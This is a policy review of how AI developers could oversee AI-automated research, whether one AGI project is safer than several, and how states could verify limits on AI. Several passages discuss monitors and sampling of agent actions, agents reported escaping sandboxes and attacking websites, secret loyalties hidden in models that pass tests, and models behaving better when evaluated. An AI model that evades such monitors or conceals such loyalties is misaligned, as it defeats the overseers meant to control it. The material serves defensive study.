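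No company has tried these audits. The shortage of independent experts that limits other external audits would limit these too. Companies under pressure from rivals might lower the pass mark. Understanding is also not enough, because a team can fully understand a dangerous change and still approve it. But the audits would measure something that no developer now reports, and a pilot without penalties would cost a company little compared with a training run.

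### Putting people at the gates

Other proposals would have people make decisions at a few critical points. Ginns and colleagues would require human approval for every successor model. They would also make AI systems that do research act only through a gateway, ordinary software that allows approved operations and records each one. A copy of the record would be kept outside the company so that the company could not alter it unnoticed. Any monitoring system could freeze the work immediately, but only a person on an external review panel could restart it. The panel could go to a government body without the consent of the company's board.

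Under this design, work stays frozen until somebody has examined it, whereas normally it continues if a tired reviewer does nothing. But frequent false alarms would put the panel under heavy pressure to restart work quickly. Ginns and colleagues tried the design on paper against five hypothetical incidents, based on behaviour seen in experiments, and judged that it would stop three before they took effect.

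Bodkin and colleagues describe two more ideas. Eli Lifland and colleagues would cap the computing power that companies devote to making AI more capable, and require a delay before a company uses a new model for AI research. The delay would give people time to study the model before the company used it to help develop the next one. Alan Chan and colleagues propose "oversight red-teaming", in which a company directs an AI system to subvert the company's research process, for instance by sabotaging experiments, to test whether the usual safeguards detect it.

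### Can checks and samples replace reading?

Optimists doubt that people need to read everything an AI system produces. Factories inspect samples of their products, and banks rely on software to flag suspicious payments. Automated checks could examine all of the system's work, limits on its permissions could contain the damage from mistakes, and people could review a sample and the hardest cases.

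Some evidence supports them. The company that He and colleagues studied moved much of its reviewing to machines, and the share of changes it had to reverse did not rise. OpenAI has a monitor that pauses an agent's long sessions so that a person can decide whether the agent should continue. IT Brief New Zealand reports that when OpenAI replayed a small set of cases in which a model had misbehaved, its new controls caught far more of the bad actions than before. However, tests on known cases show little about how the controls would handle new ones.

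Each substitute also has a weakness. Random sampling, for example, can miss rare faults. If agents take 10,000 actions and a person reads 500 of them at random, that person has a more than 99% chance of seeing a fault that affects 1% of the actions, but only a 5% chance of seeing a single dangerous action.

An automated monitor can check all of an AI's actions, but it raises false alarms. Suppose it catches 99% of bad actions and wrongly flags 1% of good ones. In 100,000 actions with 10 bad ones, it would produce about 1,010 alerts, only 10 of them real. Checking them at five minutes each would take 84 hours, and the reviewer would soon learn to expect a false alarm. A monitor that raised a tenth as many false alarms would be much more useful, even if it caught slightly fewer of the bad actions.

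Limits on permissions are the most dependable of the three because they don't require anyone to notice a problem. For example, Blycha and colleagues describe a system Nvidia sells that confines each agent to an isolated environment and can quarantine it from separate hardware. But the incidents under investigation in September included agents escaping environments meant to contain them. Limits on permissions also can't prevent harm from actions the agent is allowed to perform, such as writing the code that will train the next model.

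Sampling and automated checks are therefore a reasonable substitute where mistakes are common enough to show up and easy to reverse, as in most ordinary software. They are a much weaker substitute when the change is to a model's training or to the monitors themselves. A flaw in such a change can pass into every later model, and the company may have to retrain the model to remove it.

Developers could test how far they can trust substitutes for full human reading by planting known flaws in their real work. An outside evaluator would insert a few hundred, some made to look accidental and others hidden by a capable model, without telling the reviewers how many or when. It would then compare full human reading with sampling, automated monitoring and combinations of them. It would measure the share of flaws each method caught, how long it took, and whether anyone stopped the work in time. The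 evaluator should remove every planted flaw before it could affect a real model.

Repeating the test with each new generation of models would matter more than any single score. Companies could justify leaving most AI-written work unread if automated checks caught the hidden flaws as reliably as careful readers did, and kept doing so as the models improved. If the catch rate fell with newer models, companies would need to slow their AI researchers to a pace that people could follow.

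## Is one AGI project safer than several?

A company that slowed its AI systems' research to a pace its staff could follow might lose its lead to a rival that didn't. Supporters of a single project mainly fear an accident during such a race. Merging the rivals into one project would remove the pressure to race, at least within one country or alliance. But the people running the merged project would have AI that nobody else could match, and opponents mainly fear that they might use it to seize power that no court or election could take back.

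### A race between two teams

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams trying to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c* and chooses a safety level *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score finishes first. Its AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

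Each team's capability is a random number between 0 and *μ*. When *μ* is large, skill decides most races and a team gains little by cutting corners. Enmity, *e*, measures how much the teams mind losing. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, so it doesn't care who wins if *e* is 0 and considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster if *e* is 1.

Suppose there are two teams, *μ* and *e* are both 1, and neither team knows its own capability or its rival's. Each wins half the time. If one team lowers its safety by 0.01, its chance of winning rises by about 0.01, and each extra win is worth *s* to it. But in the half of cases it would have won anyway, it has added 0.01 to the chance of disaster, at an average cost of 0.005. The team therefore gains by cutting safety as long as 0.01 × *s* is more than 0.005, which is true until *s* falls to 0.5.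 At that point neither team can do better by changing its safety level, and the chance of disaster is 50%. For *n* teams the same reasoning gives

*s* = *μ* / (*e* × *n*),

up to a maximum of 1.

Armstrong and colleagues also give formulas for teams that know more. With *μ* still at 1, the chances of disaster are:

| What each team knows | Two teams, *e* = 1 | Two teams, *e* = 0.5 | Five teams, *e* = 1 | Five teams, *e* = 0.5 |
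|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 50% | 0% | 80% | 60% |
| Only its own | 67% | 56% | 83% | 72% |
| Everyone's | 67% | 42% | 83% | 67% |

In every case here, the danger falls with less enmity and rises with more teams. Knowledge also adds danger, because a team that knows it is weak has a reason to take more risk. In other cases, more teams can occasionally help. If *μ* is 4, *e* is 0.5 and each team knows only its own capability, the chance of disaster is 4.7% with two teams and 4.0% with five. Only weak teams skimp on safety in that case, and the most capable of five teams is rarely weak.

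When every team's capability is public, the leader's safety level is its lead over the second team divided by *e*. If *e* is 1, a leader that is 0.3 ahead accepts a 70% chance of disaster, and one that is a full point ahead accepts no risk of disaster.

A team with no rivals at all would take every precaution, so a single project would be perfectly safe. That result follows from the model's assumptions, which leave out a good deal:

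- What the winner does with its AI. A working AI counts as a full success even if its owner becomes a dictator.
- Dangers that remain however careful a team is, because nobody yet knows how to make superintelligence safe.
- Accidents before the finish, or at a team that loses.
- Any chance for the teams to watch one another and slow down together.
- Governments, which can regulate the teams, and thieves, who can steal from them.

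### How much the number of companies matters

Economists have since filled some of these gaps. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models companies that divide limited resources between speed and safety. In the model, adding companies shifts the industry's resources towards speed. Beyond a certain number of companies, they all race even though each expects reaching AGI to leave it worse off. Dziuda explains to her university's public policy school (UChicago Harris, 2026) that a catastrophe would hit a company whether or not it took part, so it may as well try to win.

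These results favour fewer companies but not necessarily one. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that a cautious public project could lead private competitors to behave more carefully. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026) point out in *AI Safety and Competition* that competition can even slow companies down, because a company may delay its product to learn from its rivals' experience.

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, attaches illustrative numbers to the race. The model covers the period from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Extra months give safety research time to reduce the danger. With *N* companies, each accepts another month of delay only if it reduces the total hazard by at least

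*N* × *r* + *κ* × (*N* − 1) × *π*.

Here *r* is the monthly discount rate, *κ* measures how much a head start improves a company's odds of winning, and *π* is the winner's prize as a share of the industry's value. The first term grows with *N* because each company bears only part of the danger its speed creates. The second term is the value of getting ahead of the others.

| Companies | Hazard reduction needed for a month's delay | Length of the period | Chance of catastrophe |
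|---|---|---|---|
| One, or several under a common speed limit | 0.25% | 69 months | 6% |
| Two | 5.0% | 28 months | 53% |
| Three | 8.3% | 18 months | 75% |
| Four | 10.6% | 15 months | 81% |

Gan took the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and fitted the model so that three racing companies would produce that figure, so the probabilities are not forecasts. If the starting figure is 25% instead, a common limit reduces the chance of catastrophe to about 4%.

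The top row matters most for the choice between one project and several. With one company, the formula reduces to *r*, as it does when a binding rule sets the same pace for everyone. So in this model, several companies under an enforced speed limit are as safe as a single project, without putting all the AI under one company's control. Voluntary restraint lowers the risk much less. If only one of three companies slows to the ideal pace, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%. Gan adds that the White House Accord does nothing to slow the race because it sets no speed limit.

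### When rivals can see each other stop

The teams in Armstrong and colleagues' model choose their safety levels once, but real companies can react to each other. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study two companies that can stop at any time but can't restart. When the danger is high enough, each wants to stop if the other does. If each sees immediately when its rival stops, both stop before the danger goes far beyond that point. If each learns too slowly that its rival has stopped, both may continue until there is a disaster. The same can happen if each company suspects that its rival will never stop.

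In a later model by the same economists (Fudenberg and Koh 2026, *Cooperating against Catastrophe*), companies can pause and resume development while safety research advances at a steady rate. They find that self-interested companies always race when the danger is low and may race or hold back when it is moderate, while only restraint is stable when it is high. Restraint becomes harder if companies can hide their internal AI models, because a company that cheats can build a larger lead before its rival responds.

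This is compatible with the 2013 finding that information is dangerous, because that finding concerned information about rivals' capabilities. A company has a reason to hurry if it learns that a rival is close behind, but confirmation that the rival has stopped gives it a reason to stop too. Outside evaluators could therefore help most by confirming that a company has paused training, without revealing how capable its unreleased models are.

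### What the companies have done

The heads of the leading companies describe a problem much like the one in these models. Fudenberg and Koh recount that in January 2026 Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind was asked whether he would support a pause if every competitor paused too. He answered, "I think so." Amodei agreed, but said an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach. By September both were calling publicly for a slower pace.

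OpenAI's pause in training and Anthropic's delay for security show that developers can sometimes pause despite competition. But OpenAI paused only after its agents had attacked outside websites. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that several leading developers have voluntarily adopted common safety measures, though the evidence on how well these work in the long run is limited.

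An experiment suggests why a company that falls behind may be the most dangerous. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), pairs of people chose repeatedly between safe development, which moved them one step, and unsafe development, which moved them one and a half. Unsafe choices also brought a higher immediate payoff but raised the player's own risk of a setback at the end, to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%.

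Raising the maximum from 60% to 90% did not significantly change how often people chose the unsafe option. They chose it more often when they had fallen behind, and a rival's unsafe move in the previous round nearly doubled the odds of an unsafe reply. The researchers had not planned these last two comparisons, and the effect of race position was not significant in every analysis. Each player risked only a private loss, so the experiment can't show how people behave when one competitor's mistake could kill everyone.

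### How a few people could take over

In all these models, the winner's success is a good outcome, but opponents of a single project think the danger may begin there. Dictators have always needed soldiers and officials to carry out their orders, so a coup can fail if enough of them refuse. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that advanced AI could remove this protection.

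A head of state could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey only the head of state. An executive, engineer or foreign spy could also train a secret loyalty into a model, which would behave normally in tests. If that model later helped build its successors, it could give them the same loyalty. An army that used those models would be giving control of its weapons to systems that obeyed someone else.

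A small group could also keep the strongest models to itself and use them to plan, hack, persuade and design weapons. Because a developer can run many copies of a model, a few people could have the equivalent of an enormous expert staff, without the risk that an employee would resign or talk to a journalist.

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar propose safeguards against each danger. Developers should train models to refuse to help anyone, including the developer's own executives and the head of state, seize power illegally. AI systems in government and the armed forces should follow the law instead of one person's orders. Independent experts should search models and training records for secret loyalties, and strong internal security should prevent staff from tampering. Developers should also disclose what their models can do and share the most powerful abilities with several independent bodies,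 so that no small group has sole use of them.

A coup of this kind would still need AI that can do much of the work of an army and a civil service, which takes robots and factories as well as software. Building the robots and factories would give people time to notice. But an elected leader who already commands an army could begin a coup with far less AI and hardware.

Some of these safeguards are stronger when several projects compete. Rival companies employ people who can find a secret loyalty in a competitor's model and would gain by exposing it, and a government can buy from more than one supplier. Competition protects better against a coup by a company than against one by a president, because a president has authority over all the American companies.

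### The first project as a world government

Competition between AGI projects protects the public only while no project gets far ahead of the others. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) describes how the first project to build AGI could come to rule the world without anyone planning it.

The argument assumes that developers can make AGI obey. Someone must then decide whom it obeys when its written rules are unclear or need to change, most obviously the project's governing board. If AGI leads quickly to superintelligence, the board might be able to automate nearly the whole economy, build an army, disarm other states and stop anyone else from building superintelligence. The board would then give power back only if it chose to.

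A private company is the least likely to get that far, because its government can watch it and take it over by force. A government project has no such check at home, although other countries could threaten war or withhold chipmaking equipment. Forethought therefore thinks this scenario strengthens the case for a project led by several democracies under temporary rules. Each country's share of the vote would be fixed, because a country with AGI might otherwise multiply its population, perhaps with digital citizens, to gain votes.

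Forethought prefers a coalition of democracies to a global democracy partly for a numerical reason. Moving from one ruler to 100 million represented people is a gain of eight orders of magnitude, while moving from hundreds of millions to all 8 billion adds only about one more. But counting in orders of magnitude makes excluding most of humanity look minor. If the coalition represented 800 million people, 7.2 billion would have no vote in what might become their government. Forethought also supports its preference with a survey of 24 countries, in which 64% of people thought rule by a strong leader or the military would be good, compared with 31% in the countries most likely to join the project.

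The scenario depends on how large the first project's advantage becomes, which depends on the length of its lead and the pace of AI research. If AI has doubled the pace of research, a company's three-month lead equals six months of progress at the old pace. If AI has multiplied the pace by 30, the same lead equals seven and a half years. In that case, power could end up concentrated in one project even if there were several at the start.

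### Should there be one Western project?

Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) tentatively concludes that merging Western AGI development into a single project would probably do more harm than good, because it would concentrate power.

A single project would have fewer systems to defend against theft, but it would be a more tempting target, and foreign spies might attack it earlier and harder. If the project grew large enough, it could have more staff and buildings to protect than all the separate companies combined. Forethought sees no reason in principle why the American government couldn't secure several projects, but adds that its researchers are not security experts.

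A single project could pause without losing ground to another Western developer, but it might still race China. Suppose the United States is 24 months from AGI and China is 30. If a merger pools American chips and saves six months, the American lead grows from six months to 12, which allows a longer pause near the end. But if China responds by merging its own projects and also saves six months, the lead is six months again and both countries have less time to prepare. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that officials in such a race might accept a double-digit risk of losing control of AI if they thought the alternative was falling behind. A government that had merged its companies to beat China would also find a pause harder to explain.

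Merging AGI projects could either speed up or slow down development, even if China did not respond. Pooling chips would allow larger training runs, but a merged project would probably have more bureaucracy and try fewer ideas.

The clearest difference is that several projects provide more independent checks than one. Competing companies can examine each other's models, hire each other's dissatisfied staff and compete to look responsible. They also have to sell their best models to keep up, which gives the rest of the world access to powerful AI. Rules could require a single project to offer the same access and accept outside checks, but Forethought has seen no convincing explanation of what would stop the project from ignoring those rules once it had enormous power.

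Forethought adds that a good version of either arrangement would be much better than a bad version of the other, and suggests ways to combine them. A central project could do only the main training and safety tests, then share models slightly behind its best with companies that would adapt and sell them. Or several companies could continue developing AI, but need a central body's approval to train a much more capable model. Forethought's later series includes a proposal for an international project that would restrict only the most dangerous abilities, above all automated AI research, while encouraging useful ones such as forecasting.

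Forethought would also limit the leader's advantage directly, by requiring it to sell rivals the weights of models trained with a tenth of the effective computation used for its best model. If each year training computation quadruples and algorithms become three times as efficient, a tenfold gap is about 11 months of progress. The rule limits the gap in computation rather than in time, so it would still work if research sped up. But every sale would create another copy of the weights that someone could steal.

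### Facts that would favour one side

A single project looks better the more likely a race is to end in disaster. Let *a* be the chance of losing control of AI, and *b* the chance that somebody uses AI to seize power if that doesn't happen. The chance of one or the other is

*a* + (1 − *a*) × *b*.

Suppose *a* is 10% and *b* is 15% with one project, while *a* is 20% and *b* is 5% with several. The totals are nearly equal, at 23.5% and 24%. If better safeguards reduced the single project's *b* to 10%, its total would fall to 19%. If its *b* were 20%, its total would rise to 28%. Forethought's researchers put the danger from misaligned AI below 10%, which they say is lower than many people's estimates and helps explain their verdict. Someone who considers extinction much worse than dictatorship would weight *a* more heavily than these totals do.

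Evidence that governments can enforce a common speed limit would weaken the case for merging, because the companies could then get most of the safety benefit while staying separate. The case would be stronger if companies repeatedly broke such a limit or no government was willing to impose one. It would also be stronger if the United States had a large lead over China and a merger didn't provoke China to close it.

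The case for several projects depends largely on whether rivals would prevent a seizure of power. Three projects have three sets of leaders who might attempt to seize power. If each set is as likely to try as the leaders of a single project would be, three projects are safer in this respect only if competition reduces an attempt's chance of success by more than two-thirds. That is plausible if the projects stay within a few months of each other and can inspect each other's models, but much less plausible if one pulls far ahead.

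The case for a single project depends just as heavily on its vetoes. Suppose five overseers can each block a dangerous order, and each has a 30% chance of doing so. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one blocks it is 83%. If one president chose all five and can dismiss them, they may all give the same answer, which would bring the chance closer to 30%. Governments could test whether the overseers were independent before the project built anything dangerous. Each overseer could order an unannounced halt to an ordinary training run, against the wishes of the project's leaders, and record whether the machines stopped, how long that took, and whether the overseer still had the job a month later.

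## Can states agree on limits and verify them?

An enforced speed limit on AGI development could make development by several companies about as safe as a single project, but an American limit would not bind Chinese developers. The United States and China would have to agree on a limit, and neither would keep to it for long without evidence that the other was complying.

### What international bodies could do

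International bodies could do much more than verify limits. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) groups the jobs they could do into four institutions.

| Institution | Job | Existing examples | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commission on Frontier AI | Assess the science of AI's risks and opportunities | The UN's climate panel | Little research to assess; political pressure on the experts |
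| Advanced AI Governance Organisation | Set safety standards, help countries meet them and perhaps inspect | The UN's civil aviation agency; the International Atomic Energy Agency | Standards take years to write; countries need a reason to join |
| Frontier AI Collaborative | Buy or develop advanced AI and give poorer countries access | Gavi, which funds vaccines | Useful models may also be dangerous ones |
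| AI Safety Project | Bring researchers together to work on safety | CERN | Companies may not share their models; the project may take safety staff away from them |

The commission needs the least trust between governments, since experts can assess evidence even when their governments disagree, while an inspectorate needs the most, because governments must let foreign inspectors into their data centres. Ho and colleagues suggest that states could encourage others to take part by refusing AI products from countries that fall short of international AI standards, just as many refuse flights from countries that fall short of aviation standards. That would put real pressure on a small country, but much less on the United States or China, which have large home markets and build most of the leading models.

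### Finding the chips

In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) divide verification into three tasks: finding the chips, ruling out a large training run on known chips, and confirming that reported test results are genuine. They assume the cheater is a government prepared to spend billions of dollars.

| Task | Method | Readiness | How a cheat could defeat it |
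|---|---|---|---|
| Find the chips | Track new chips from the factory | Possible now if the chipmaking countries cooperate | Use chips sold before tracking began, or steal some in transit |
| | Count chips on site | Ready now, but labour-intensive | Show the inspectors dummy servers |
| | Time a chip's replies to distant servers | About a year against smugglers, longer against states | Extract the chip's secret key |
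| Rule out a large training run | Rerun a sample of the declared work | Needs a data centre that both sides trust | Hide the run in hours that nobody checks |
| | Slow the links between groups of chips | Needs minor changes to existing equipment | Train in ways that need less communication |
| Confirm that tests are genuine | Run the test in a sealed part of the chip | Early versions exist | Break the seal, or train the model to recognise tests |

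Tracking new chips is realistic because so few companies can make them. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) note in *How to Catch a GPU* that TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all advanced processors, three firms make the fast memory they need, and only ASML makes the most advanced lithography machines. Existing chips are harder to track. Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace many of the rest, leaving around a million unaccounted for.

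Satellites can find the largest sites. A data centre with 10,000 H100 chips draws about 10 megawatts and needs a cooling plant that is unusually large for the building. The cooling equipment for 1,000 chips looks like a hospital's or a supermarket's, and 100 chips fit in a shipping container. One automated classifier of satellite images recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four smaller ones. A government could make a site harder to find by deliberately hiding it, and Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 chips.

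How much this matters depends on the limit. MIRI's draft treaty bans training above 10²⁴ FLOP, another proposal sets the limit at 10²⁵, and Aguirre's sets it at 10²⁷. If each chip performs 4×10¹⁴ useful operations per second, hidden sites would break these limits in the following times:

| Hidden site | 10²⁴ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP | 10²⁷ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 chips | 29 days | 9.5 months | 79 years |
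| 10,000 chips | 2.9 days | 29 days | 7.9 years |
| 100,000 chips | 7 hours | 2.9 days | 9.5 months |

So a limit of 10²⁷ FLOP is fairly easy to police today, because only an enormous hidden site could break it within a year. A limit of 10²⁴ is much harder to police, because a site that looks like a supermarket from above could break it in a month. But the higher limit would not stay adequate if better algorithms keep cutting the computation needed about threefold a year. A model that takes 10²⁷ FLOP today would then take 10²⁴ in a little over six years, and governments would have to lower the limit to a level they could no longer police.

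There is good reason to start tracking new chips early, even before anyone agrees on a limit. Once tracking works, a hidden site can use only chips bought before then, and those become outdated.

Inspectors also have to make sure that the chips are real. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) cites as its main warning an American indictment of three men connected with the server maker Super Micro. Prosecutors allege that the men illegally shipped servers to China and replaced them with non-working replicas that had copied labels and serial numbers. One allegedly posed as an assistant from a local law firm during an inspection. Avellar and Grunewald therefore want companies to submit their representatives' names and credentials in advance. Inspectors would check the people they meet against that list and confirm that the machines work. Officials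 could also demand, at short notice, that an owner send back a randomly chosen chip.

Timing a chip's replies would need fewer visits. A signal in optical fibre travels about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a chip that answers a server within a 4-millisecond round trip is at most about 400 kilometres away. A smuggler can delay the answer but can't make it arrive sooner. Each chip identifies itself with a secret key, which must be protected because a thief who extracted it could answer from another machine near the server. Avellar and Grunewald think the method could be in use within about a year for export controls, where it only has to make smuggling more expensive. Scher and Thiergart estimated that chips secure enough to resist a determined government would take at least two years.

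### Checking what known chips are doing

After finding the chips, inspectors have to show that nobody used them for a banned training run. The owner could keep a log of all the work, and inspectors could rerun parts of it to see whether the results match. They would then add up the hours they couldn't verify. If a site has *n* chips that each perform *r* operations per second for *T* seconds, and inspectors can't account for a share *u* of the work, the owner could have hidden a run of

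*C* = *u* × *n* × *r* × *T*.

At the same chip speed, 100,000 chips perform about 1.3×10²⁷ operations in a year. To rule out a hidden run of 10²⁴ operations, inspectors would have to account for 99.92% of the chips' work. To rule out a run of 10²⁷, they would have to account for only about a fifth. Rerunning work also requires a computing centre that both governments trust not to leak the owner's secrets, and no such centre exists.

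Scher and Thiergart think slowing the connections between chips is especially promising. Inspectors would divide the site into groups of perhaps 128 chips, with fast links inside each group and slow ones between groups. Chips that train a large model together have to exchange corrections constantly, and each round can be about 200 gigabytes for a model with 100 billion parameters. A page of text is only a few kilobytes, so the slow links would let the chips answer users but not train a large model together.

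However, researchers are already finding ways to train with less communication. Much of today's training also has a model attempt tasks and learn from its scores, and these attempts look like ordinary use. Slow links would make a violation more expensive but not impossible.

Inspectors could also monitor the link between a data centre and the outside world, comparing the traffic with what the owner declares. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) focuses on this approach. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six largely independent layers of checks. Three use technology: security features in the chips, taps on the cables between them, and sensors that measure power use. The other three rely on whistleblowers, interviews with staff and ordinary intelligence work.

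Governments could start using the human sources almost immediately, but Baker and colleagues expect that a cheat could get around the technical layers until engineers make substantial progress on them. They are still optimistic, because they could outline a plausible answer to every problem they found, though few of those answers have been tested against serious attempts to cheat.

### Confirming that tests are genuine

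A government might agree to test its models for dangerous abilities and share the results. Its rival would want to know that the tests used the real model, but the government would want to keep the model's weights secret. Some chips can already run a program in a sealed area that even the machine's owner can't inspect. Both sides would approve the test in advance, the test would run in that sealed area, and a digital fingerprint of the weights would show that the model tested was the one in use.

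Existing chips may not withstand tampering by a state that has them in its own laboratory. A more serious problem is that the seal would prove which model was tested, but not how that model behaves elsewhere. A model may behave better when it recognises an evaluator, as Transluce's work on models that adapt to their users suggests.

### Restricting research

Limits on computation become weaker as algorithms improve, so MIRI's draft would also restrict research. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) examines how compliance could be checked. Scher, who co-wrote the draft, leaves open which research to ban, although that choice affects how easy the ban is to verify.

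Many algorithmic advances need little computing power. An analysis Scher cites found that researchers developed about half of the advances behind Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 with less computing power than eight H100s provide. The draft treaty would leave clusters twice that size undeclared, and Scher knows of no method that could find them all. But many ideas that work in small experiments fail at full scale, so researchers eventually need larger clusters to test them, and those are easier to find.

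Inspectors who miss secret research have a second chance to catch it when the team tries to use the results at scale. A team might invent a better training method on a few hidden chips and then want to use it in a large data centre. If inspectors reviewed the code for every sizeable training run at declared sites, they could look for methods that nobody had published or registered. To avoid these reviews, the team would need a large hidden site as well.

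Scher lists 28 verification mechanisms. Inspectors could work full time inside AI companies, as American nuclear regulators have done at power plants since 1978. AI could screen the companies' code and report only suspected violations, which would protect trade secrets. Scher considers whistleblowers and intelligence work the most effective mechanisms for detecting covert projects. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays informants 10% to 30% of the fines it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. Governments could also offer asylum to an informant's whole family.

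Informants are most useful when many people know the secret. If each person involved has a 1% chance of revealing a project in a given year, and they decide independently, a project of 500 people has a 99% chance of exposure that year. A project of 20 people has an 18% chance. If AI agents do most of the research, the smaller team could be enough, and the agents are unlikely to become informants. Scher concludes that secret data centres are the hardest problem, because once AI can do the research, a violator needs chips but hardly any experts.

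A ban could still slow research a great deal even if some people evaded it. Most companies and investors would obey it, and Scher guesses that total effort would fall to between 1% and 10% of its previous level. If progress fell in proportion, a year of advances would take 10 to 100 years. Scher calls the figure speculative, and capable AI agents could make the remaining effort far more productive.

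Legal powers also have little effect if nobody uses them. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, any member can demand a short-notice inspection of any site in another member country, which has no right to refuse. No member has ever demanded one. A government could also abuse such powers. Scher considers whistleblower programmes among the mechanisms least open to abuse.

### The Baruch Plan

In 1946 the United States, the only country with atomic bombs, offered to give them up. Its advisers, who included the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, had concluded that inspection alone would fail because civilian nuclear plants could make material for bombs. They proposed an Atomic Development Authority that would own or control uranium mines and dangerous plants worldwide. Inspectors would not have to judge a country's intentions, because any enrichment plant outside the authority would itself be a violation.

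Bernard Baruch, a financier, presented the plan to the United Nations on 14 June. He added that violators should always be punished, and that no permanent member of the Security Council should be able to veto the punishment. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its existing ones only after the controls were working. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed that countries first ban and destroy the bombs and agree on controls afterwards. He also insisted on keeping the veto.

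Each side was asking the other to take the first risk. Soviet leaders expected inspectors to reveal military sites in their closed country, and they expected a Western majority on the authority to control their nuclear industry. Without a veto, they couldn't stop the same majority from voting to punish them. American leaders would not destroy their bombs in exchange for a promise they couldn't check. The Soviet Union was also secretly building its own bomb, so a plan that froze the American lead in knowledge had little appeal. At the end of December, the UN's atomic commission approved the plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The plan could not go ahead without Soviet agreement, and the Soviet Union tested a bomb in 1949.

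The International Atomic Energy Agency, founded in 1957, has a more modest role. It helps countries use nuclear energy and checks that they don't divert material to weapons, but it owns no mines or power plants. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, countries without nuclear weapons accept inspection of all their nuclear material. The five recognised nuclear powers keep their weapons and choose which civilian sites to open to inspection. The agency's board can report a violation by majority vote, but only the Security Council can impose binding punishment, and those five countries still have vetoes there.

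The agency therefore avoided both disputes that defeated Baruch's plan by asking very little of the great powers. Its inspectors failed to discover a secret weapons programme in Iraq before the 1991 Gulf War because they checked only the sites Iraq had declared. The agency has since sought access to undeclared sites, but only in countries that accept an additional agreement.

An AI agency on this model would have the opposite problem, because it would most need to inspect the United States and China. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 is a more useful precedent for inspecting major powers. The United States and the Soviet Union destroyed nearly 2,700 missiles under it, and each stationed inspectors outside one of the other's missile factories for 13 years. The treaty came four decades after Baruch's proposal, and each country had thousands of other nuclear weapons to rely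 on if the other cheated.

### Where the nuclear comparison breaks down

Limits on AI are harder to enforce than limits on nuclear weapons, partly because chips don't leave radioactive traces as uranium does, which inspectors can pick up with a cotton swab years later. The amount of uranium needed for a bomb also stays roughly constant, while the computation needed for a dangerous model keeps falling. Thieves can copy a model's weights in hours, and the copies remain even if the original is destroyed.

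AI is also much harder to separate from civilian life than nuclear weapons were. Governments built the first bombs and owned the plants, but private companies own most AI chips and use them to serve more than a billion people. Inspectors at a data centre have to distinguish forbidden work from everyday uses such as help with homework, a problem that doesn't arise at a missile factory, where every missile is a weapon. Hiroshima had also shown what a nuclear bomb could do, whereas governments still disagree about whether superintelligence is dangerous, or even close.

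Limits on AI are easier to verify than nuclear limits in one respect, because far fewer countries can make advanced processors than can mine uranium. But this advantage may not last. According to Reuters' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said that China was ordering few of the American chips it could legally buy because it was trying to build its own supply. He thought China was probably many years behind. If it catches up, tracking new chips would also require inspectors in Chinese factories.

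### Sabotage instead of agreement

If states can't agree on limits, they may try to stop one another by force. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that states already have the means to do so. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang founded the data company Scale AI. The three expect that a state close to a decisive lead in AI would threaten its rivals' survival, and that those rivals would sabotage its project before it could finish.

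They call this "mutual assured AI malfunction", by analogy with mutual assured destruction in nuclear war. A rival could begin with spying, then secretly corrupt a training run, then attack power supplies or cooling systems, and finally bomb the data centre. Because every government would know this, none would openly bid for dominance. Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to state in advance what would provoke an attack, and to build data centres far from cities so that an attack would kill fewer people.

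Sabotage requires no treaty or goodwill, which makes it attractive when diplomacy fails. The Stuxnet computer worm, widely attributed to the United States and Israel, is a partial precedent. It destroyed about 1,000 of Iran's centrifuges around 2009 and 2010 without starting a war, but Iran replaced them and continued enriching uranium.

Critics doubt that the threat of sabotage would be reliable. A country can retaliate after a nuclear attack, but it has to sabotage a rival's project before the project succeeds. If a government has a 70% chance of noticing the project in time and its sabotage has a 70% chance of working, the project survives 51% of the time. David Abecassis, who also worked on MIRI's draft treaty, argued in 2025 that deterrence would need clearer and earlier red lines. There is no obvious sign that superintelligence is near, and progress through better algorithms may not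 require new buildings that satellites could see.

Supporters reply that foreign spies can probably penetrate AI companies and that the largest training runs can't be hidden. This is plausible for companies as open as today's, but a government that expected sabotage would tighten security, disperse its chips and move them underground. Those steps would make both sabotage and later inspections harder.

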